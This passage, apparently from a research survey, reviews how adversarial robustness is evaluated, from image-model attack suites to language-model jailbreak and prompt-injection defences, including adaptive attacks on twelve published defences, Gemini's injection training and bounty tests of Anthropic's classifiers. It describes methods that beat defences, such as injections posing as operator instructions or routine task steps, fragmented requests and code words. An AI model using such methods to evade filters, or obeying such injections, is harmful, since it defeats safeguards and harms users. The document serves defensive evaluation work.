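- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, which tries random changes, keeps those that help and uses no gradients

Croce and Hein use two measures of loss because the usual one fails on very confident networks. If a network's score for the correct class is 200 points above the next, the network gives the next class a probability of about 10^−87. Standard 32-bit arithmetic stores that as zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Their alternative loss is a ratio of differences between scores, so multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change it. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 80% after the search with the usual loss and 41% after the search with the new one.

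AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of its four attacks fools the network on it. This matters because two attacks might each fool the network on a different half of the images. A k-winners-take-all network had accuracies of 40%, 32%, 79% and 20% when the four attacks were scored separately, and 18.5% when they were combined. The third attack had no effect on accuracy, which was already 79% without an attack.

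Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random component. Accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported for all but one of the models. It was more than ten percentage points lower for about a quarter of them. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only three points, from 47% to 44%.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes evaluations of more than 120 models, over 80 of which researchers can download through a common library. Models on the same list face the same limit on the attacker's changes, so their scores are comparable. If someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model, the leaderboard can reflect it, because it shows each model's best known accuracy estimate beside its AutoAttack score (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically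 Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

AutoAttack computes new images for each network but does not adapt to how a particular defence works. Under AutoAttack, the k-winners-take-all network kept 18.5% accuracy, which was much closer to the truth than the 52% the network's developers had reported. But a tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a network of the same design, though the exact version may have differed. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

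Researchers have since automated part of the tailoring. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches for a suitable combination of known techniques for each defence. On ten of 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or better. However, the program can only combine techniques that people have already given it.

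### What adversarial training has achieved

The most robust CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 was trained with additional data and classified 59.5% of attacked images correctly. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network's accuracy on unattacked images was 89.7%, compared with about 95% for a good network without adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the better of two networks correctly classified 28.4% of attacked images and 59.2% of unattacked ones.

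*VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the newest adversarially trained networks come closer than early ones did to the accuracy of normally trained networks on ordinary images. The gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100. Some researchers have argued from theory that robustness inherently reduces accuracy, while others think that better training could make networks both robust and accurate.

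These scores apply only to the kind of change the test allowed. Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained against small changes to every pixel has only limited robustness to attackers with a different kind of limit. For example, Croce and Hein also tested networks against changes with a total distance of up to 0.5, measured as in randomised smoothing. An attacker with that limit could change a single pixel value by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, about 16 times the usual limit per value. Min-max training under the usual limit never includes such an image.

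RobustBench therefore keeps separate rankings for different kinds of limit, and another for common image corruptions. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, suggest that developers who claim general robustness test it by rotating and shifting the images, applying common corruptions and adding random noise.

### Signs that an evaluation is weak

Carlini and colleagues also list signs that an attack has failed because of a mistake in the test. Each is a result that a properly working attack should never, or almost never, produce.

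An attack with many steps can do everything a one-step attack does and then continue, so if it finds fewer adversarial examples, its search has probably got stuck. The tester should also keep adding steps until the success rate stops rising. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps, a check that the networks trained to disagree would have failed. They treat any rise in the success rate as a sign that the original search was too short.

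Athalye and colleagues go further and call limits on the attacker's computation meaningless, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. This rule is sensible when the attacker has a copy of the model, but it fits a live service less well, since each query costs money or risks a ban.

Attackers with full access to a model should do at least as well as those without it, because they can always run the weaker attack. The defence that encoded pixels as ones and zeros failed this check in its developers' own tests, where its accuracy was 80% under a full-access attack but 67% on adversarial examples made using a different network. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, because the full-access attack can do better on average and still fail on images where the weaker one worked. Random guessing should not beat a gradient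 attack either, and they suggest checking this by trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images.

Allowing larger changes should never reduce an attack's success rate, because every smaller change is still allowed. With unlimited changes, an attack should always succeed, since the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Even at a limit of 0.5 per pixel value, where every image can become the same grey square, accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10% if the attack is run properly. The developers of the error-correcting codes defence reported nearly 40% at that limit. They took the steep fall in accuracy up to that point as evidence that their defence did not work by spoiling the gradient, but the remaining 40% showed that it did.

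Tramèr and colleagues add that an adaptive attack should almost always do much better than one that ignores the defence. When the two give similar results, the adaptive attack has probably not been adapted well. Similar results were one of the clues that led them to retest the defence that mixes images at random.

A warning sign suggests that the test is flawed, but it takes a better attack to show whether the defence is broken. A defence can also be weak when its test shows no warning signs. The defence with a detector for each class showed no sign of a spoiled gradient, yet an attack with a better choice of target cut its accuracy by almost two-thirds. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mindlessly, because a useless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences do not meet every recommendation.

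The checks also depend partly on the domain. With images, an attack that can change the image without limit must succeed, so if it fails, the test is faulty. Language models lack such a clear reference point. Schwinn and colleagues observed in 2025 that even attackers who could type anything needed considerable manual effort to break them.

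## Language-model defences tested by adaptive attacks

Developers of language-model defences mostly ignored the lessons of the image retests. According to Nasr and colleagues, they usually tested against old prompts or ran a general attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the image retests, attacked twelve published defences and got past all of them. Three of the twelve change the model through training, which is harder to do against attacks on text than on images.

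### Training against attacks on text

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier may be happy with any wrong label, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot wants a particular harmful answer. Adversarial training for language models therefore looks for the change δ to a harmful request x that makes a harmful answer h most likely. It then teaches the model to give a safe answer s instead. As Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues explain in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), the training maximises

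E[ log p(s | x + δ) − log p(h | x + δ) ] + E[ log p(y | u) ].

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and y is a good answer to an ordinary request u. The first term rewards the refusal, the second penalises the harmful answer, and the third rewards normal helpfulness. Without the third term, the model can end up refusing everything.

R2D2 was the first method of this kind to make a language model more robust against several attacks. It runs GCG inside the training loop, so δ is a string of tokens added to the request. Finding one such string takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes to compute gradients. R2D2 reduces this computation by renewing its attacks only every few training steps, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that a single weight update still took 26 minutes on one GPU.

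Their own method, continuous adversarial training, changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The search can shift each embedding slightly in any direction, and the result need not match a real token. It takes only ten steps, and each shift is at most 5–10% of the average size of an embedding. A weight update took 3.2 seconds, though with a quarter as many examples as R2D2, and the whole training run needed 299 times less computation than R2D2's.

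Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to test whether the protection carried over to real text. The attacks succeeded much less often, and in the best cases never. But the test used only 40 harmful requests, so even when all 40 attacks failed, the true success rate could still be about 7%. All three attacks were also older than the defence.

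The same study found a flaw in how researchers had evaluated R2D2. They had used the chat template, the formatting that marks each speaker's turn, when testing safety but not usefulness. When Xhonneux and colleagues used it for both, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests that had the same grammatical form as the harmful ones in its training data.

Latent adversarial training applies adversarial changes to the hidden states that the model computes from the embeddings. Its developers wanted to protect against failures they had no examples of. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, it sometimes helped remove a model's response to secret triggers that an attacker had planted in the training data.

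Circuit Breakers also works on the hidden states, but without searching for worst-case changes to them. It trains the model so that the hidden states behind harmful text move away from their original values, while those behind ordinary text stay roughly the same. When the model starts to produce something harmful, its output should then break down, whatever prompt led to it.

Two further methods, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, address prompt injection. The developer puts the user's instructions and outside material in separately marked parts of the input, plants simulated injections in the outside material, and trains the model to follow only the user's instructions. The model only learns to respect this separation and, unlike a database, cannot enforce it.

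### How the twelve-defence study worked

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, all of which improve their prompts by trial and error:

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's gradients to choose tokens, as GCG does. The researchers found them unreliable on language models and used them on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model. It gets five tries at a target in each session, with feedback after each try, and training then makes its more successful behaviour more likely.
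- **Search attacks** have a language model write variations on earlier prompts, eight at a time. A second model rates the results from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries per scenario.
- **Human attackers** competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part.

The researchers tested each defence only with the attacks they thought most likely to work against it. For jailbreaks, they used the harmful goals in HarmBench. Most of the prompt injection tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated emails, calendars and travel bookings while reading text that an attacker can alter.

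The attackers also had different levels of access. Those who used automated methods against filters could see each filter's decision and confidence score. The attack on Circuit Breakers used the probability the model assigned to a harmful target text, which an ordinary chat window would not show.

Automated attackers can learn to exploit the scoring, so the researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand. In one run against StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times. Language models tend to continue such repetitions, so the high score did not show that the defence had failed.

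### Results by type of defence

The table gives the highest attack success rate that Nasr and colleagues report for each defence in their main tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the protected model for the four filters and the two prompting defences against injection.

| Type | Defence | Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
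| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Redirects harmful internal representations | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Separates instructions from data | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Separates instructions from data | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or as an attack | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Same | 94% |
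| Filter | Model Armor | Same | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Same | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% |
| Secret check | MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy at performing the attacker's task instead of the user's. It was about as high as with no defence.

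Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, compared with 96% for the search attack. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

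### Why training and filtering failed

The three training defences used models trained on attacks that developers had generated with a mixture of fixed rules and optimisation. In most of its attempts, the reinforcement-learning attacker got past these defences with text that imitated instructions from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early adversarial training on images, which also failed when developers trained against weak or precomputed attacks. The models had learned to resist the attacks used in training, but an adaptive attacker could look for others.

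A later paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), also finds that adversarial training remains brittle when its examples cover too few attack strategies. Neither study shows that adversarial training would fail in the same way if it searched for attacks during training. Nasr and colleagues did not test R2D2 or continuous adversarial training.

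Many of the injections that succeeded against the filters looked like ordinary office text, such as a note about a company procedure, and presented the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task. A filter that blocked every such note would also block legitimate ones. The table shows how much the filters already interfered with ordinary work by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of the static attack | Success of the search attack |
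|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. PromptGuard had little effect on either ordinary work or the attacks. A developer could make PIGuard less strict, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their small advantage at an acceptable false refusal rate. They still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers, because filters are easy to add and stop some simple attacks.

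Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request to remind the model of its task, did not help much either. An injection presented as part of that task is consistent with the reminder. The attack on Data Sentinel also avoided open conflict with the user's instructions by redefining the terms of the task, so that the model did the attacker's work while appearing to do the user's.

### The human contest

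The contest's 40 challenges covered five defences and ten models. Participants wrote text for the agent to read, saw the agent's reasoning and actions, and learned whether their attack had worked. They did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, but each challenge had at least one winner.

People collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attack tried, while the search succeeded in 69%. As a group, people also needed fewer queries. However, this compares a single run of the search with a crowd that was usually in the hundreds for each scenario. The search's results varied a good deal between runs, so several runs would probably have done better.

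Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the automated search. The search was therefore about as good as a strong individual, though people did not put equal effort into every scenario. The contest supports inviting many attackers more strongly than it supports choosing people over automated search.

Attackers beat every challenge, but most individual submissions failed. In one challenge against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. At that lower rate, about one in 250, an attacker who keeps trying can still succeed. In another challenge, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 29% to 44% when Spotlighting was added.

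These rates are a poor measure of the defences because the organisers also awarded $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions. The rates therefore depend partly on how aggressively those people shortened their prompts and on how many beginners took part.

### Objections to the study

The search used by Nasr and colleagues seldom needed its full budget of 800 queries per scenario, which weakens the objection that they gave their attackers unrealistic resources. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was 14 against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 against PIGuard. The highest median was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. An attacker can also practise a prompt injection on their own account before sending it to the victim, so the victim's provider may see only the final attempt.

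It is less realistic to assume that attackers can see a filter's confidence scores, since few services would show them to a stranger. An automated search can use the scores to measure how close a failed attempt came to getting past the filter. The scores probably made the automated attacks more efficient, but people in the contest also got past filters without them, and without even knowing that a filter was there.

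Nasr and colleagues argue on principle for assuming a strong attacker. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how a system works, because a test should measure the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's lack of knowledge or resources. Defences can legitimately rely on attacks requiring a lot of computation, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can muster, while an attacker can buy a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

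A stronger objection is that most of the defences they tested were research systems. Three of the four filters were small classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and the fourth was Model Armor, a commercial Google product. The results cannot be applied directly to the much larger filters that companies have built for their most capable models.

The researchers also left out defences such as CaMeL (2025), in which an agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have changed the plan, so the attacks would have failed. Such designs suit only tasks where the agent doesn't need to change its plan in response to what it reads, but they are an important exception to the poor results.

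The attack success rates cannot be used to rank the defences, as Nasr and colleagues say. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a chosen phrase, while an attack on Meta SecAlign had to make an agent take a specific action. The rates of 100% against StruQ and 96% against Meta SecAlign therefore do not show which defence is stronger.

### Other retests of published defences

Other researchers have reached similar results with other attacks. Earlier in 2025, Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight prompt injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). The 2026 study of task alignment compared the strongest static and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Static attacks had low success rates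 against PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, but adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50% of the time. That is well below the rates in the twelve-defence study, which used different attacks and mostly larger models.

Circuit Breakers had already failed a separate retest by Schwinn and Geisler, who made three modifications to the embedding attack its developers had used in their own evaluation. The modified attack succeeded every time on both published models. An attack that changes embeddings requires a copy of the model, so that result alone would not have worried a company that keeps its weights private. The attack by Nasr and colleagues was more troubling for such a company because it produced prompts that anyone could type.

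JBShield, which monitors a model's activations, also failed. It uses them to score how harmful a prompt appears and how much it resembles a jailbreak, and it blocks the prompt only if both scores are high. Its developers reported that adaptive versions of GCG never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found neither a full description of those attacks nor the code, so they designed their own.

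JBShield caught nearly all strings optimised only to suppress the model's tendency to refuse, and the attack success rate was 6% in the best-performing version. Strings optimised only to lower the harmfulness score evaded the detector, but in about half of the cases the model gave no harmful answer. Combining the two aims raised the success rate to 53%. The jailbreak score stayed high for every string, but lowering either score was enough to evade detection.

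The 53% success rate excludes 12 of the 100 harmful requests, for which the search found no suitable string. Counting those as failed attacks lowers the rate to 47%. Derya and Sunar then recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt and repeated the attack. The attack succeeded in 44–64% of the cases where the search found a string, so the weakness did not depend on one particular threshold.

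Derya and Sunar also built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures how strongly the model's activations point towards refusal at five token positions in each of three layers. It flags a prompt if the 15 values together resemble neither those of ordinary harmless prompts nor those of ordinary harmful ones. An attacker who suppresses the refusal therefore risks detection, because doing so makes the pattern of activations unusual.

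Derya and Sunar's best attack, made with full knowledge of this defence, succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. Most attempts reached the 600-step limit, but the successful ones took 181 steps on average, so a somewhat higher limit might not have helped much. However, all of these attacks added strings of tokens, and the defence caught only 58% of the prompts from PAIR, an older attack that writes fluent text and was not adapted to this defence. Derya and Sunar tested a single model, and everyone who took part in the attack had helped build the defence.

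### DataFilter

DataFilter, from October 2025, shows how far a developer's own adaptive test can differ from a stronger one. Most filters block suspicious text, but DataFilter tries to remove only the injection. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to read the user's request alongside the untrusted text, then copy out that text without the injected instructions.

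Wang and colleagues started with 19,000 ordinary examples. They trained the filter on each one unchanged, so that it would learn to leave harmless text alone, and on three copies with different simulated injections. Early versions of the filter tended to add made-up endings after deleting an injection. Wang and colleagues corrected this by cutting some of the training texts short and training the filter to stop where the text stopped.

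The filter needs the user's request as input because outside material often contains legitimate instructions, such as a to-do list in an email. An earlier version without this input stopped every static attack on AgentDojo, but it did so by deleting anything that looked like an instruction. The final version reduced the average success rate of static attacks from over 40% to about 2%. GPT-4o, the model it protected, completed 79% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with the filter and 81% without it.

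Wang and colleagues then wrote attacks aimed at DataFilter itself, such as telling it to treat the injection as clean text. These succeeded at most 1% of the time. The researchers could have reported from these results that DataFilter had passed an adaptive test, but they continued testing.

Wang and colleagues also tested DataFilter with the search attack from the twelve-defence study, using results supplied by Sitawarin, who had developed the attack. It succeeded in 83% of scenarios. Some of the successful injections were written to look like a necessary step in the user's task, as in the earlier study. DataFilter still did better than the four other defences in the comparison, against which the attack's success rates ranged from 93% to 99%, and it added little delay or expense. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the failure and recommend the filter as a practical measure for the short and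 medium term.

### Adversarial training in Gemini

Google has tested adversarial training on a widely used commercial model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how the company trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections that try to steal private information. They prepared the training data in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations in which an agent used tools such as email and had access to private information.
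2. They ran automated attacks to find injections that made the model leak the information, and used these to generate thousands more.
3. They produced a safe answer to each attack by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept only answers in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

They then trained the model to imitate the safe answers and did further adversarial training with reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether the protection extends to an unfamiliar tool.

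Shi and colleagues attacked the new model with three methods. TAP and Actor Critic write injections in natural language, while Beam Search adds random-looking tokens. Each attack had to produce one injection that worked across many unseen conversations, because a real attacker would not know what the victim had been discussing. The table shows the success rates when the target was a passport number. Gemini 2.0 had no defence against injection in these tests, and both models ran without outside filters.

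| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but most of that drop came from Beam Search. TAP worked almost as well as before on the calendar tool and needed only 2,160 queries to find its injection, so an attacker would choose TAP. The two models also differed in ways other than the training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack in natural language. If so, the comparison may understate how much the training helped.

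Before these attacks, the team had tried 1,799 stored prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. That test used different tools, so the 18% is not directly comparable with the 94.6%. Still, Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on that test.

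The adaptive attacks did worse than the static ones in eight of the 24 combinations of attack and defence on Gemini 2.0. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the attack's search misleading feedback, much as obfuscated gradients do with images. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

Adding a warning to the prompt made a much larger difference to the calendar result than adversarial training had. The warning came after the untrusted text and told the model not to reveal private information. TAP succeeded in 10.8% of cases against Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone, and in 6.2% with both the warning and adversarial training. But the warning would also hinder users who want to share such information with someone they trust, and Shi and colleagues think it probably works better in this simple test than it would against more complex attacks.

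Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5. Their evidence includes the model's score on a public leaderboard, where it matched other leading models. This is a weaker check than comparing two versions of the model that differ only in adversarial training.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

By 2026, companies were using much more capable attackers for both training and testing. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a model trained to find injections automatically, which had been very effective against the company's earlier models. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6 adversarially and described the result as "much more robust to prompt injections" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). In this kind of training, the attacker and the defending model can improve together, which avoids the main weakness of a fixed training set. But the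 defending model may learn to resist that particular attacker, so a fair test needs one that was not used in training.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a test that shows how much a defence's result depends on the attacker's ability. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) set 16 AI agents to work on each of 100 scenarios. The agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Together they could make up to 320 queries per scenario. An attack succeeded if the target model took a specified action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session.

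Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most robust model in the test, withstood every attack within the first 150 queries when the attacking agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models. But when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries, and in 34 with the full budget. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did far worse, each withstanding the strongest attacker in only one scenario.

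Kurakin and colleagues note that prompts from a large contest for human attackers, run by Gray Swan, now succeed against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. Those prompts are a static attack set for any model released after the contest, so the low rate is consistent with the agents' much higher one.

Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless actions for their test so they could measure whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might record a false blood pressure reading and still refuse to send out a password, so the success rates may be higher than for plainly malicious goals. The researchers also switched off Gemini's outside defences. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker with only 25 queries succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios.

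*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against a long adaptive attack, in which an automated attacker tried to make models reveal secrets hidden in their instructions. The attacker eventually defeated every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A check in ordinary application code, which examined each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Its task was unusually simple, because a program can search an answer for a known secret, whereas an output filter against weapons advice has to recognise harmful content that could take any form.

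Each defence's developers or their colleagues ran the tests that produced the good results for this check, for Derya and Sunar's detector and for Gemini 4 Argon. Outsiders still need to confirm these results with a strong attack of their own, because DataFilter also looked almost unbreakable until Wang and colleagues tested it with someone else's attack.

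## Human red-teaming of output filters: the Constitutional Classifiers

Three of the four filters in the twelve-defence study were small classifiers. Anthropic protects its Claude models with filters built from full language models, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, and it has invited hundreds of outsiders to attack them. The filters screen for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published how many queries and hours the attackers spent and how often they succeeded, so readers can judge how strong the evidence is.

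### From written rules to a filter

Each filter starts from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that define permitted and forbidden content. The chemical weapons constitution, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. For the first system, published in January 2025, Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into training data in four steps:

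1. They had a model without safety training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. They translated and paraphrased these texts, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. They gave a model descriptions of jailbreak techniques and had it write new attacks.
4. They added harmless material from contractors, so that the filters would learn what to leave alone.

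Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned two language models on the data. The input classifier receives the whole request. The output classifier receives only the answer, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. Because the output classifier has no access to the request, they also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a private code.

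This is adversarial training applied to a filter. In preliminary experiments, the team had also trained the model itself on successful attacks, but the protection did not carry over reliably to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. A filter is also easier to update, because the developer can edit the rules and generate new data without retraining the model that answers.

### The first bounty programme

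Anthropic ran the first test through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times.

For two months, participants looked for a single method to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about weapons. They knew how the system was designed. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high on the rubric as an unguarded model's answer. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it covered. For most of the programme, they could resubmit a report once after learning which of its answers had passed.

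None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

The often-quoted figure of over 3,000 hours of red-teaming is the low end of a range. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They divided the usage logs into time slots and counted a participant as working in any slot in which they sent at least one query. They chose the slot length to match the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. Participants may have overstated their hours, which would make all of these numbers too high.

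A more serious limitation is that the filters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. No company could run such a service, so the test showed only that a very strict filter could withstand these attackers. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system to filter content about chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It reduced the success rate of a large set of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. But that was a static test, and the bounty participants had not attacked the new system.

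The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the strict system. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Nearly all the protection came from the classifiers. The rate was low even without safety training, probably because participants had reworded the questions so heavily that the model's answers no longer contained what the grader checked for.

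Sharma and colleagues give a rough example of what the result could mean for someone following a long process. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. It also ignores other ways a determined person could fill in a missing step, such as looking it up elsewhere.

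### When the filter works and the service does not

One report in the first programme seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. They did not count it because the classifier had worked. That makes sense in a test of the classifier, but the same error on a live service would still have given an attacker the text.

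*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the second system, lists reliable infrastructure as a security requirement for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that software bugs could act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the service from end to end.

A filter also has to be switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Red-teamers who attack a correctly configured filter would not find this gap. Finding it requires listing every route to the model and checking that the filter is active on each.

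### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers, which it put online for a week. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's updated announcement, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, because the second required feeding the model parts of the answer on the last question. The other two participants used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

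No participant succeeded completely in the first five days of the challenge. The extra time may not be the only reason some succeeded later. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, so the winners may have started late or worked harder once there was money to win. Anthropic eventually paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have investigated suspicious users and retrained the classifiers. The grader wrongly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic estimates that correcting this would have changed the outcome of only 0.26%.

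### A classifier that reads both sides

Further red-teaming of the separate filters exposed the two weaknesses described earlier. Attackers could scatter a request in fragments or have the model answer in innocent-looking code words. In response, Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then checks the answer together with the request as the model writes, so it evaluates a coded answer alongside the instructions for the code.

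The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the separate filters, because a larger model now had to process the answers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by adding a small classifier that screens every exchange and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one for final classification. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, so the two-stage system uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger one on every exchange. The first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of that total.

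The production system, published in January 2026, replaces the small classifier with an activation probe. After each token t, the probe computes

p_t = σ(wᵀψ_t + b).

Here ψ_t is a long list of Claude's activations for that token, taken from every layer. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in the list w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total, z, into a probability of harm.

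Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. With a first stage that needs almost no extra computation and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the system uses about 0.055 units of compute per exchange, roughly an eighth of the two-stage system's 0.43.

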